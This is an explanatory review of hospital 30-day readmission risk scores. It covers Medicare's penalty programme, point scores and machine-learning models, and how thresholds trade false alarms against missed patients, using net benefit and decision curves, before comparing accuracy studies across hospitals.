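# Hospital Readmission Risk Scores: False Alarms, Clinician Trust and the Evidence for Safe Use

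## What readmission scores are and what they set in motion

A readmission risk score estimates how likely a patient is to return to hospital soon after going home. Hospitals calculate it during the stay or on the day of discharge, using facts such as earlier admissions, diagnoses and blood tests. They use it to choose who gets extra help, called a care-transition intervention, such as a medication review, follow-up calls, a home visit or an early appointment with a doctor. Few hospitals have enough staff to give this help to everyone, so in practice they use the score to ration it, and when the score is wrong, nurses spend time on the wrong patients.

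"Soon" nearly always means within 30 days. The standard definition comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Ghosh, Khezrimotlagh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions Using Limited Structured Electronic Health Record* that it covers every unplanned return to an acute-care hospital as an inpatient, for any reason, within 30 days of discharge from a first stay. A patient treated for heart failure who is readmitted three weeks after discharge because of a fall therefore counts, but one who returns for scheduled chemotherapy does not. A good score has to reflect general frailty more than the course of any one disease, which makes the prediction hard.

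Readmissions follow nearly 20% of Medicare patients' hospital stays, according to *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020). The rate tends to be lower among adults of all ages. It was 13% in late 2016 at the three Maryland hospitals studied in *Assessment of Machine Learning vs Standard Prediction Rules for Predicting Hospital Readmissions* (Morgan, Bame and colleagues, 2019). Ghosh and colleagues cite 3.8 million readmissions in the United States in 2018, at an average cost of $15,200 each, or about $58 billion in total.

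### The Medicare penalty

Medicare pays hospitals by the stay, so a readmission used to bring in a second payment and no penalty. Since October 2012, the Affordable Care Act's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has cut Medicare payments to hospitals with too many readmissions. Many hospitals responded by setting up prevention programmes that rely on risk scores. Researchers have argued over whether the penalties also increased deaths.

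CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* lists the six groups of patients whose readmissions count towards the penalty: those treated for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting lung condition), and those who had coronary bypass surgery or a planned hip or knee replacement.

For each group CMS calculates an "excess readmission ratio". A summary of this year's rules, Health Policy Alternatives' *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System and Long-Term Care* (2026), sets out the arithmetic. A statistical model estimates each patient's chance of readmission at that hospital, given the hospital's record, and CMS adds these chances up. It then does the same sum for the same patients as if an average hospital had treated them, and divides the first total by the second. A ratio of 1.10 means 10% more readmissions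 than an average hospital would have had. CMS compares the result with the median of a peer group, meaning hospitals with a similar share of patients who qualify for both Medicare and Medicaid, the insurance for people on low incomes. The hospital's payments for the year are then multiplied by a factor:

payment factor = the larger of 0.97 and 1 − (payments for excess readmissions ÷ payments for all discharges)

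The 0.97 floor limits the loss to 3%. The cut applies to every base payment for a stay under traditional Medicare, not just those for the six groups, so a hospital with $100 million in such payments could lose up to $3 million because of readmissions among its heart, lung and joint patients. Most hospitals lose far less. In August 2026 Health Policy Alternatives reported an estimate of 0.48% of payments for the hospitals facing a penalty, which would be $480,000 for the same hospital.

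The programme is cutting payments to 2,334 hospitals (80%) in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, up from 2,304 (78%) the year before, according to CMS data reported in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). These are the first penalties to count patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose over traditional Medicare. CMS has also shortened the period used to calculate penalties from three years to two. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will become a seventh condition in fiscal year 2030. Because penalties are based on past hospital stays, patients who have left hospital since July 2026 already count towards that year's penalties.

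The penalty and the scores measure different things. CMS judges a whole hospital, years later, on Medicare patients in six groups. A risk score ranks individual patients, often adults of every age and diagnosis, while there is still time to intervene. A hospital could therefore prevent many readmissions among 50-year-olds with kidney disease without changing its penalty.

### The scores in use

The simplest scores are point totals that a nurse can add up on paper. Carl van Walraven and colleagues developed LACE, which is named after its four inputs: length of stay, acuity of the admission (whether it was an emergency), comorbidity (the patient's other diseases, which a standard index weights and adds up) and emergency department visits in the previous six months. In the modified version that Morgan and colleagues tested, 10 points or more means high risk.

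HOSPITAL, also an acronym, has seven inputs: blood haemoglobin, blood sodium, discharge from a cancer service, whether the patient had a procedure during the stay, the type of admission, the number of admissions in the past year, and length of stay. A total of 0 to 4 means low risk, 5 or 6 intermediate, and 7 or more high. Both scores need the length of stay, so neither is final until the patient is about to leave, which is late to start arranging help from a pharmacist or social worker.

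Machine-learning models use far more variables. Morgan and colleagues built one, the Baltimore score, for their Maryland hospitals. They started with more than 8,000 candidate variables from the electronic record and kept 382. The model combines decision trees with a neural network, and the team trained it on two years of the hospitals' own discharges before testing it on the next four months. The argument for a local model is that hospitals differ in their patients and record-keeping, but somebody has to build the model and keep it up to date.

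Many hospitals use a ready-made model instead. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record systems in the US, includes a readmission model in its software that calculates the score from the record, without anyone filling in a form. (The Baltimore score also draws on Epic records, but it is not Epic's model.) Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that, among hospitals with predictive models of any kind, 74% get at least some from their record vendor.

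In the 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals that Richwine and colleagues analysed, roughly two-thirds used predictive models of some kind (69% in their table, 66% in their text), and 57% had one running inside the electronic record. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% had a model in the electronic record in 2024. The 2024 figure leaves out hospitals that answered "don't know", while the 2025 figure counts them as non-users, so the drop does not show that hospitals are giving up on prediction.

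Neither survey reports readmission scores as a separate item. The closest item is the use of models to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care, which 59% of hospitals did in 2025. In 2024, Chang and colleagues found predictive models in the records of 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system and 37% of independent ones. Of the hospitals with such models, 58% said they checked all or most of them after putting them into use.

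### From score to phone call

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, runs one of the best-documented programmes that use a readmission risk score to help patients. It introduced this Transitions Program hospital by hospital between January 2016 and May 2017, and early analyses linked it to fewer readmissions. Marafino and colleagues describe the steps between the score and the help patients receive.

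Suppose a 78-year-old woman with heart failure is due to go home on a Thursday. At 6 a.m. that day, the record system calculates her risk of readmission as 31%. The threshold is 25%, so the system flags her and automatically assigns her to the programme. Later that day, a case manager comes to her bedside and explains what will happen.

The case manager phones the patient within 24 to 48 hours of her return home, goes through her discharge instructions and listens for anything she has misunderstood. The case manager can bring in a pharmacist for problems with her pills, or a social worker for problems with money or transport. The patient also gets an appointment with her own doctor within the first few days. After that the case manager calls every week, or more often if needed, until day 30, when the patient "graduates".

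With a score of 45% or more, she would have had a call every other day in the first week, at least two calls in the second and one a week after that. Patients without social support also get this heavier schedule, regardless of their score. At 24%, she would have had usual care, meaning whatever the discharging doctor thought appropriate.

Hospitals generally set a threshold according to how many patients their staff can take on, so the difference between 24% and 25% is not a medical one. A programme with twice the case managers could set a lower threshold. Kaiser's score predicts readmission or death within 30 days, so a flagged patient who dies at home in the second week counts as a correct prediction.

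### Right and wrong flags

A flagging system has four possible outcomes, which a phone app that warns of rain can illustrate. Suppose it rains on 20 days out of 100, and the app warns of rain on 30 days. It rains on 15 of the days with a warning (true positives) and stays dry on the other 15 (false positives). Of the 70 days without a warning, 5 are rainy (false negatives) and 65 are dry (true negatives).

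Most measures of accuracy are fractions of these counts. Sensitivity is the share of rainy days that had a warning, 15 out of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of dry days that had no warning, 65 out of 80, or 81%. Positive predictive value is the share of warnings that were followed by rain, 15 out of 30, or 50%. For readmission scores, readmission takes the place of rain, and a flag takes the place of a warning.

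Two further measures apply to the forecast percentages themselves, before anyone picks a threshold. The AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen rainy day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the percentages match how often it rains. If a model is well calibrated, it rains on about 30 of every 100 days with a 30% forecast. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every forecast from a well-calibrated model would make the percentages much too low, but the AUC would stay the same because the order of the days would not change.

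A pathway like Kaiser's acts on a fixed risk threshold of 25%, so if the model overstates risk, too many patients cross it and the case managers' lists fill up. The Baltimore score avoids this problem by only ranking patients. It can place a patient in the top 10% for risk, but it does not estimate that patient's chance of readmission.

Morgan and colleagues worked out what would happen if their hospitals flagged that top 10%. In round numbers, their percentages imply these counts:

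| | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 670 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 1,020 | 8,640 | 9,660 |
| Total | 1,420 | 9,310 | 10,730 |

Specificity is 93%, so only 7% of patients who stay home are wrongly flagged. But these patients outnumber those who return by more than six to one, so the positive predictive value is only 37.5%, and more than six flags in ten are false alarms. Sensitivity is 28%, which means most readmitted patients were never flagged. Flagging only the top 5% raises the predictive value to 43% but lowers sensitivity to 16%. With the same model, a hospital can move the threshold to reduce either false alarms or missed readmissions, but not both.

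### Predictable is not the same as preventable

All these measures concern prediction, but the hospital wants to prevent readmissions, and some that are easy to predict are impossible to prevent. A patient with advanced lung disease and five admissions in the past year will very likely be back, and a weekly phone call may do nothing about it. Another patient, at modest risk, is about to take a double dose of a new blood thinner because the label confused him, and one call would prevent the mistake.

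Marafino and colleagues point out that a predicted risk of 60% does not show what the risk would be with help. Help might not lower it at all, or might lower it by 10 percentage points while lowering another patient's risk from 30% to 10%. In the second case, a programme with one place left would do better to give it to the patient at 30%, but a programme that selects by risk will give it to the patient at 60%. Hospitals that flag patients by risk are assuming that those most likely to return also gain most from help, often without noticing the assumption.

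Researchers also draw conclusions about prevention from results about prediction. In Maryland, the modified LACE score caught 55% of readmissions by flagging 34% of patients, and the Baltimore score caught the same share by flagging 24%. Morgan and colleagues take such gains to mean that hospitals could prevent a similar number of readmissions while helping fewer people. That follows only if patients flagged by the Baltimore score respond to help as well as those flagged by LACE, and their study did not test any intervention.

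Once staff act on a score, its errors become difficult to count. If a flagged patient gets phone calls from the programme and is not readmitted, the data don't show whether the calls kept her out of hospital or she would have stayed out anyway. Only the second case is a false positive. The Maryland figures avoid this problem because they come from the months before clinicians saw the Baltimore score, when it could not have changed anyone's care.

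## What a false alarm costs and what a missed patient costs

A lower threshold catches more readmissions but raises more false alarms, so a hospital has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to reach one more patient who would otherwise be readmitted. It can use decision theory to calculate that number from what the help costs and how often it works, neither of which the score measures.

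### One hospital, two thresholds

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients, and 150 of them would be readmitted within 30 days without extra help. Its managers are considering two risk-score thresholds. Threshold A is low, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 48%. Threshold B is higher, with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 89%. Hospitals using risk scores in patient care have reported figures close to each pair. Suppose also that the care-transition intervention prevents 10% of readmissions among the patients enrolled in it.

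| | Threshold A | Threshold B | Help everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients enrolled | 562 | 191 | 1,000 |
| True positives | 120 | 97.5 | 150 |
| False positives | 442 | 93.5 | 850 |
| Readmitted patients missed | 30 | 52.5 | 0 |
| Positive predictive value | 21% | 51% | 15% |
| Readmissions prevented | 12 | 9.75 | 15 |
| Number needed to treat | 47 | 20 | 67 |

The fractions are averages. The number needed to treat is how many patients must get the help to prevent one readmission. It equals 1 ÷ (positive predictive value × share of readmissions prevented). For threshold A, that is 1 ÷ (0.21 × 0.10), or about 47.

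For a hospital already using B, moving to A means enrolling 371 more patients to prevent 2.25 more readmissions, or about 165 more enrolments for each extra readmission prevented. A's average of 47 enrolments per readmission prevented, a little more than twice B's 20, understates this because it includes the high-risk patients whom B would have enrolled anyway.

In real data, too, the number needed to treat rises as hospitals enroll patients at lower risk. Alkayali, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility*, studied 617,841 discharges from the Mayo Clinic's 19 hospitals and assumed that help prevents 20% of readmissions. The number needed to treat was 6.7 if the hospitals enrolled the 5% of patients at highest risk, 8.7 for the top 10% and 11.6 for the top 20%. For just the patients added by going from 10% to 20%, it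 works out to about 17. The 20% effect comes from research linking outpatient follow-up to fewer readmissions, and Alkayali and colleagues call their results illustrative. If the true effect were 10%, every number needed to treat would double.

### Net benefit

To choose between A and B, the hospital needs to put true and false positives on one scale. The usual way is to ask at what risk of readmission the help would be only just worth giving. This is the break-even risk, p (the literature calls it the "threshold probability"). The formula for net benefit, with n as the number of patients, is:

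net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

The fraction p/(1 − p), where p is the break-even risk, is the weight given to one false positive relative to one true positive. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. That doctor's break-even risk is 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. A manager who would enrol up to ten patients to reach one who would otherwise be readmitted likewise considers missing that patient nine times as bad as enrolling one unnecessarily.

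For threshold B at p = 10%, the calculation is 0.0975 − 0.0935 × 1/9 = 0.0871. B is therefore as useful as a score that flagged 87 of the 150 patients and raised no false alarms.

| Net benefit | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold A | 0.0967 | 0.0709 |
| Threshold B | 0.0926 | 0.0871 |
| Help everyone | 0.1053 | 0.0556 |
| Help no one | 0 | 0 |

At a 5% threshold, one true positive is worth 19 false positives, and the hospital does best to ignore the score and help every patient. At 10%, B is the best choice. Both columns use the same patients and the same score, so the best choice changes only because the threshold does.

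Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that these comparisons depend on two readmission rates. A score beats helping no one only if the rate among flagged patients (the positive predictive value) is above the break-even risk, p, and it beats helping everyone only if the rate among unflagged patients is below p. With threshold B, 6.5% of unflagged patients and 51% of flagged patients are readmitted, so B is better than both policies whenever p lies between those rates.

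Threshold A is never the best choice. Patients between the two thresholds return at a rate of 6.1%, and those below A at 6.8%. If p is low enough to justify enrolling the first group, it also justifies enrolling the second, which puts everyone in the programme. If the score sorted lower-risk patients properly, the group below A would have the lower rate. A hospital that found this pattern in its own data, with enough patients to rule out chance, should conclude that the score does not separate its lower-risk patients.

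### Decision curves

The hospital may not know its break-even risk, or its doctors may disagree about it. A decision curve deals with this by plotting net benefit for a range of values of p. At each value, the analyst flags every patient whose predicted risk is at least p and calculates the net benefit from the true and false positives. The graph also has a flat line at zero for helping no one and a line for helping everyone that falls as p rises, crossing zero where p equals the overall readmission rate (15% in the example). A score is worth considering over the range where its curve is above both lines.

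Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, warn against choosing a threshold by finding the highest point on the curve. Decision curves usually fall from left to right, so the highest point will tend to be at a very low threshold whatever the intervention. An analyst can draw the curve from predicted risks and outcomes alone, so information about the intervention's costs or benefits has to come from another source.

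Poor calibration can also lead to intervening with patients whose risk is too low to justify it. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts twice each patient's real risk, used with a break-even risk of 6%. Patients with a predicted risk between 6% and 12% get the intervention, although their real risk is between 3% and 6%, below the break-even point.

Several teams have published decision curves for readmission scores. Halac, Cocucci and Camerlingo (2025), in *Predictive machine learning model for 30-day hospital readmissions*, studied a 200-bed hospital in Argentina and found their best model most useful for break-even risks between 5% and 25%. They chose a cut-off of 10% because they preferred false alarms to missed readmissions. The results were much like threshold A's, with a sensitivity of 82%, a specificity of 44% and a positive predictive value of 16%. *A Machine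 Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission* reports an advantage for patients with diabetes at break-even risks from about 1.6% to 30%. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, report an advantage from 5% to 50% in Taiwan. They add that this does not establish any benefit from using the score, which triggered no care in their study.

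These wide ranges are less reassuring than they look, because each curve is based on the assumption that p already reflects how well the help works, and a hospital can be badly wrong about that.

### Help that only sometimes works

The break-even risk follows from three quantities: the cost of the help (c), the loss from a readmission (L) and the help's effectiveness (e), meaning the share of readmissions it prevents among the patients who get it. Take a patient whose risk of readmission is r. Without help, the expected loss is r × L. With help it is r × (1 − e) × L, plus the cost c. The help is worth giving when the amount it saves, r × e × L, is more than c:

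act when r > c ÷ (e × L)

Kerr and colleagues write the threshold as cost ÷ (benefit + cost), where the benefit goes to patients who would have had the event and the cost falls on those who would not. Their formula gives the same threshold, c ÷ (e × L), because a patient who would have returned gains e × L − c on average and a patient who would not have returned loses c.

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) cites a price of about $236 for Transitional Care Management, Medicare's package of follow-up care, and about $16,300 for an average readmission in 2020. If the package always prevented readmission, it would pay for itself at a readmission risk of 236 ÷ 16,300, or 1.4%. If it prevented only one readmission in ten, that threshold would rise to 14.5%.

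The best policy depends on how often the help works. If it always worked, the 1,000-discharge hospital should help everyone, because even below threshold A, 6.8% of patients return. That would save about $2.2 million after paying for the programme, compared with $1.8 million using threshold A and $1.5 million using threshold B. If the help works one time in ten, threshold B saves the most, at about $114,000, compared with $63,000 for A and $8,500 for helping everyone. A small rise in the programme's price would eliminate that $8,500 saving.

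*Selecting patients for randomized trials* defines the threshold number needed to treat as the most patients a clinician would treat to prevent one event. At the same prices of $16,300 per readmission and $236 per enrolment, that number is 69. Threshold A is within this limit, with an average of 47 enrolments per readmission prevented. But moving from threshold B to A takes 165 more enrolments for each additional readmission prevented, which costs about $39,000 to avoid a $16,300 event.

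More expensive help needs a higher threshold. Bulgakov and Turchin put the cost of nurse-led "transition coach" programmes at roughly $500 a patient. If these also work one time in ten, the threshold is 31%, which is above the range where the Argentine and diabetes models showed an advantage.

Bulgakov and Turchin collected these prices to estimate the financial value of a new prediction method. A language model predicts from the discharge summary whether the patient will be readmitted, and a second, simpler model reverses the predictions it classifies as wrong. On 1,842 test discharges, the method identified 45.3% of readmissions with a positive predictive value of 35.6%. They calculate that acting on its predictions would cut the cost of readmissions by 42.76%.

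Their formula does allow for effectiveness:

saving = sensitivity × (effectiveness − cost ratio ÷ positive predictive value)

The cost ratio is the cost of the help divided by the cost of a readmission, and the analysis sets it at 0.02. It also sets effectiveness at 1.0 throughout, which assumes that the help keeps every correctly flagged patient out of hospital. If effectiveness were 0.1 and nothing else changed, the saving would fall from 42.76% to 2.0%. If the help also cost $600, the top of the range quoted for structured transitional care, the programme would lose a little money.

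A second difficulty is that the paper compares its method only with doing nothing, not with helping every patient. About 22% of the test patients returned, so by the same formula, perfectly effective help for everyone would save 91%. That is far more than the 43% the model saves on the same assumption. If the help has an effectiveness of 0.1, the model does better, saving 2.0% compared with 1.0% for helping everyone.

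All these calculations assume that one payer covers both the help and the readmission. In the US, the hospital often pays for the nurse, but when a readmission is avoided, Medicare or another insurer saves the $16,300 and the hospital loses the income from the second stay. The calculations also leave out the readmission's effect on the patient. Valuing each avoided readmission at twice its price would halve the threshold, from 14.5% to 7.2%.

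### What a false alarm uses up

The price of the programme is only part of the cost of a false positive, and the rest varies with the kind of help.

| Help | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|
| Follow-up calls | Case managers' time; the patient's time and perhaps worry |
| Medication review | Pharmacists' time; the risk of changing a treatment that was working |
| Early appointment or home visit | A slot another patient could have had; travel and time off work; sometimes further tests that nobody needed |
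| Preventive drug | The price of the drug; side effects |
| Longer hospital stay | A bed and the staff to look after it; more exposure to infection and more days away from home |

A single call costs little, but each patient on Kaiser Permanente's standard schedule gets about five. At that rate, false positives would require about 2,200 calls per 1,000 discharges at threshold A and about 470 at threshold B.

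Analysts sometimes count only the cheapest part of a false alarm. *Predictive Modeling of Hypertension-Related Postpartum Readmission*, a study of patients who had recently given birth, values a false alarm at $36, the price of six weeks of a blood-pressure drug, and a missed readmission at $20,439. By those figures, one missed patient costs about as much as 568 false alarms, so a model tuned to them will flag almost anyone. The $36 leaves out side effects and monitoring, and the $20,439 is the right loss only if the drug would have prevented the readmission.

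Keeping a patient in hospital is probably the most expensive response, and the strain it puts on the ward changes from day to day. *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (Liu, Schechtman and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of discharge decisions to weigh the risk of readmission against the congestion that longer stays cause, which increases demand on staff and may worsen care for everyone on the ward. In one version of the model, the penalty for congestion rises with the square of the number of patients. One more patient then adds about twice as much to the penalty on a ward of 40 as on a ward of 20, so the same false alarm does more harm on a busy day.

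Some costs don't depend on the type of help. "High readmission risk" can stay in a patient's record after the 30 days are over and affect how the next doctor or a nursing home sees that patient. False alarms also tire staff, who may start to ignore correct flags too. Where places are limited, a false positive can take a place from someone who needed the help. If the hospital has only 191 places but uses threshold A, and staff fill the places from the list in no particular order, they will reach about 41 of the patients who would have returned. With threshold B, they would have reached 97 or 98.

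### What a missed patient loses

Threshold B misses about 52 patients who are later readmitted. The programme would have prevented only one in ten of those readmissions, so missing these patients means losing about five avoided readmissions, worth $86,000, along with any other good the help would have done them. Counting all 52 readmissions at $16,300 each would put the loss at about $856,000 and overstate the case for a lower threshold, because a false negative costs less when the help is less effective.

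False reassurance is a separate harm, and it can make a score worse than having no score. A doctor who sees "low risk" may not arrange a phone call or early appointment that she otherwise would have. Threshold B leaves 809 patients unflagged, and 52 or 53 of them are readmitted under usual care. If low scores led staff to do less for this group and its readmissions rose by about 19%, the ten extra readmissions would offset all those the programme prevented among flagged patients. The net benefit figures above exclude this effect because they assume that unflagged patients get the same care as before.

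### Why the labels mislead

Net benefit counts every false positive as a loss, even though the extra help may have benefited the patient. A pharmacist may find a drug error that would have caused a bleed on day 40, too late to count as a 30-day readmission. A phone call may prevent an emergency department visit that would not have ended in admission.

A true positive may gain nothing from the programme. Of the 120 patients whom threshold A correctly flags, 108 are readmitted despite it. The net benefit formula spreads the 12 successes evenly over all 120 because, as Kerr and colleagues point out, it assumes that everyone who would have the event gains equally from the help. If groups of patients differ in how much they gain or how much the help burdens them, each group needs its own decision curve. If every patient differs, decision curves are no use, and the hospital would need to estimate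 each patient's benefit. Liu and colleagues' discharge model already uses benefit, prioritising for discharge the patients whose risk would fall least with more days in hospital.

Once a programme is running, the readmissions it prevents also appear in the records as false positives. With threshold B and help that prevents one readmission in ten, the apparent positive predictive value falls from 51% to 46%. If the help prevented half of readmissions, the value would fall to 26%, and a manager reading the monthly report might scrap the score even though the programme's success had caused the fall.

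Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, consider ways around this. Studying only patients who got no help fails because hospitals usually help everyone above a fixed score, leaving no unhelped high-risk patients to compare. Pausing the programme would work, but its staff would have nothing to do. The remaining option is to randomise who gets help. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, did this with 1,518 discharged patients, giving only some of them its usual follow-up calls, partly to decide whether Epic's model should replace LACE.

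The patients who got no calls give a fair test of both scores, but using them alone discards more than half the data. Chen and colleagues therefore reweight the patients who did get calls, using estimates of each patient's risk without a call and how much the call changed that risk. This method needed about 200 patients for an 80% chance of detecting Epic's modest advantage over LACE, while the standard comparison needed more than 1,000.

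## Accuracy studies: how well the scores predict, and for whom

Researchers who test readmission scores on past patients usually find an AUC between 0.60 and 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC varies partly because studies define readmission differently.

### Planned returns inflate the figures

Po and colleagues built their Taiwanese model from one hospital's 2017 discharges and tested it on the 21,081 discharges of 2018, of which 20.7% ended in a return within 30 days. The AUC was 0.816, among the highest in recent work. Calibration was also good, with predicted risk averaging 21.8% and the return rate rising from 6.5% in the lowest of four risk groups to 81.1% in the highest. The hospital's existing rule for flagging patients had an AUC of 0.527, hardly better than guessing.

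The model had only five inputs: age band, sex, length of stay, broad diagnosis group and where the patient went on leaving. One diagnosis group, "planned admission or discharge", accounted for 62.5% of the model's predictive weight. Of the patients in this group, 74% returned, many of them presumably for scheduled care. The group made up 11% of discharges and 41% of returns. The hospital's data did not separate planned returns from unplanned ones, so every return counted. When Po and colleagues refitted the model without this group, the AUC fell to 0.726. That figure is the better guide for a discharge nurse, who does not need a warning that a chemotherapy patient will return for the next cycle.

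*Predicting 30-day readmission using DRG-based hospitalization data* (Shao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.743 for 62,085 admissions at a Shanghai hospital. The paper sometimes calls the readmissions unplanned, but its data have the same weakness, because they did not distinguish planned readmissions from unplanned ones. The patients who came back had shorter stays than the rest (a median of three days against four) and were far less likely to have had surgery (28% against 65%), a pattern that regular courses of treatment would produce.

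The Mayo Clinic study, by Alkayali and colleagues, is about ten times as large. Its model used 277 variables and reached an AUC of 0.796. The average predicted risk was 16.5%, and the actual rate was 16.3%. The outcome is defined only as the first readmission after discharge, so planned readmissions may have improved the measured accuracy here as well.

At the other end, Halac and colleagues had 3,388 admissions to the 200-bed Argentine hospital and 12 inputs: age, length of stay and ten conditions. Their three models had AUCs of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.64, and calibration slopes of 0.75, 1.76 and 1.13. The slope is 1 when predictions are spread as widely as the real risks, lower when they are too extreme and higher when they are too close together. Even the best model was off by 35 percentage points on average for the few patients with a predicted risk above 20%.

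| Hospital | Discharges tested | Returned | AUC | Flagged patients who returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic, US | 617,841 | 16% | 0.80 | 57% (top 10% flagged) |
| Yunlin, Taiwan | 21,081 | 21% | 0.82, or 0.73 without the planned group | 54% (top 22%) |
| Maryland, US | 10,732 | 13% | 0.78 | 37.5% (top 10%) |
| Shanghai, China | 62,085 | 13% | 0.74 | 31% (top 27%) |
| San Martín, Argentina | 3,388 | 12% | 0.64 | 16% (top 59%) |

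Some of the figures in the last column were calculated from published counts and rates, and the column needs to be compared with the return rate. In Argentina, a flag raised a patient's estimated risk from 12% to 16%, which gives clinicians very little reason to act.

These are mostly research models. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record* gives a more typical picture of a commercial score in daily use, following the first version of Epic's model at three hospitals through 2018 and 2019. AUCs ranged from 0.716 to 0.760 for all patients and from 0.676 to 0.695 in general medicine, and 22% to 25% of flagged patients were readmitted.

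### What newer methods have added

In the 2019 Maryland comparison, Morgan and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63 for HOSPITAL, 0.66 for the modified LACE and 0.78 for their own machine-learning score. That is a large gain, but they acknowledge that the Baltimore score had an advantage because they trained it on data from the same three hospitals, while the point systems were developed elsewhere.

The gain is smaller across the literature as a whole. Ghosh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which machine learning raised the AUC by an average of 0.03 over older methods. They also cite a wider review of clinical prediction, which found that machine learning had no overall benefit over logistic regression, the standard statistical method. The 2025 systematic review *The Role of Machine Learning in Predicting Hospital Readmissions* covers US general-medicine patients, but its search included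 only papers published through 2023, so it misses most of the work with language models.

Language models have had modest results so far, even though they can use details that discharge summaries may mention and billing codes omit, such as that a patient lives alone or refused a home nurse. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) collects earlier findings, several of them from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. Clinical T5, a fine-tuned medical language model, reached 0.68 on MIMIC-IV using both notes and structured data. Conventional machine learning reached 0.65 to 0.67 on the same database, though not necessarily on the same patients. A model that combined records with a series of chest X-rays reached 0.79, but only for patients who had X-rays.

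Bulgakov and Turchin tested a language model, Clinical T5, that predicts readmission from the discharge summary. Patients it flagged were about 1.6 times as likely to return as the average patient, roughly the same ratio as for the modified LACE, an older point system, in Maryland. The hospitals and thresholds differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the language model predicts much better. Clinical T5 is small by current standards, and a stronger model might make better predictions from the same notes.

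### Why the scores do not do better

Some causes of readmission arise only after discharge, such as a fall on the stairs or running out of tablets in the third week. Alkayali and colleagues tested this by making separate predictions for each part of the month after discharge, counting only patients who were still at home when that part began. Among the 5% of patients at highest risk in the first week, 58% returned, almost eight times the average rate. The figure was 16% for days 8 to 14, about four times the average, and 13% for days 22 to 30. The later figures are lower partly because fewer people return in those weeks, but the ratio to the average also falls by nearly half. They conclude that discharge data mostly capture how vulnerable a patient already was, and that targeting the later weeks may require recalculating the risk after the patient has gone home.

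Missing social information is the usual second explanation. Hospital records contain little information about whether anyone at home can cook, drive or read a label. Even the Mayo Clinic had no education level for 31% of discharges. But filling these gaps may help less than people hope. *Predicting Readmission Among High-Risk Discharged Patients Using a Machine Learning Model* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) included nurses' assessments of literacy, money problems, mood, daily functioning and whether the patient had a caregiver. It covered 9,028 patients in Seoul, 16.5% of whom were readmitted, and its best AUC was 0.64. A study of one hospital and six disease groups can't establish how much social information helps in general, but a few yes-or-no items on a nursing form are clearly not enough for accurate prediction.

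Scores are also less accurate when calculated earlier in the stay. In Maryland, the Baltimore score had an AUC of 0.72 at 48 hours after admission and 0.78 at discharge. The earlier score may be more useful, since there is still time to act on it. The difference was smaller in Oh and colleagues' study, where the AUC was 0.62 with first-day data and 0.64 with data from the whole stay. The Shanghai model could not run early because it uses the total bill, which is known only after the stay ends.

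Ghosh and colleagues at Penn State tried to measure this trade-off on 50,000 encounters from New York State. They compared models given only the first five diagnosis codes and first five procedure codes with models given every code, adding a standard comorbidity score to both. The best AUCs were 0.560 and 0.570, so the extra codes added almost nothing. But the codes had no time stamps, and a code's place in a list does not show when it was entered. The outcome was also any return to the emergency department, with or without admission, rather than readmission specifically. The study shows that billing codes alone predict such visits poorly, but it provides little evidence about how early a hospital can predict readmission.

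### Overfitting, leakage and new hospitals

A flexible model can overfit, meaning that it learns chance patterns in its training patients' data as well as general ones. The Korean study shows this clearly. With first-day data, the random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) had an AUC of 0.95 on the patients used to train it and 0.62 on patients it had not seen, although Oh and colleagues describe it as not overfitted. With whole-stay data, another tree method scored a perfect 1.00 in training and 0.62 in testing. Plain logistic regression scored 0.61 in training and 0.60 in testing on the first-day data. Nearly all the apparent advantage of the complex methods came from overfitting.

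Their results also show why accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is a poor measure here. Five of the six first-day models identified essentially none of the patients who returned, yet their accuracy was 83% because about 83% of patients did not return.

Oh and colleagues added artificial records of readmitted patients to their training data to compensate for the small number of readmissions. Halac and colleagues tried a similar technique in Argentina but dropped it when it worsened performance and calibration.

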